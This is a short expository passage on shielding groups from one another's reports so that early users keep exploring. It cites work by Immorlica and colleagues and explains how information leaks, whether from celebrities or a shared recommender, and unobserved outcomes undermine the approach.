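Early members make worse choices than they could have made with all the reports, and most of the benefit goes to those who arrive later. In the simplest design, early members make up a smaller share of the group as it grows, and everyone else sees the full record. In the most elaborate design, every member sees a substantial part of the earlier record.

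Shielding fails if information leaks between the groups. Immorlica and colleagues give the example of a few early celebrities whose experiences everyone can see. If the celebrities settle on the worse option, all the groups may copy them. Complete isolation can fail too. If the first members of a group can't see each other's reports and all start with the same preference, they all choose the same option, and later members may never try the other one.

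A shared recommender would create the same problem as the celebrities, because its advice would reach every group at once. To keep the groups independent, a platform would have to withhold both the recommendation and other people's choices from them. The proofs also assume that people find out how their choices turned out. That is reasonable for choosing a restaurant, but people who judge a news story may never learn whether it was true. On questions like that, shielded groups can still supply independent judgements, but they can't learn from their own mistakes.
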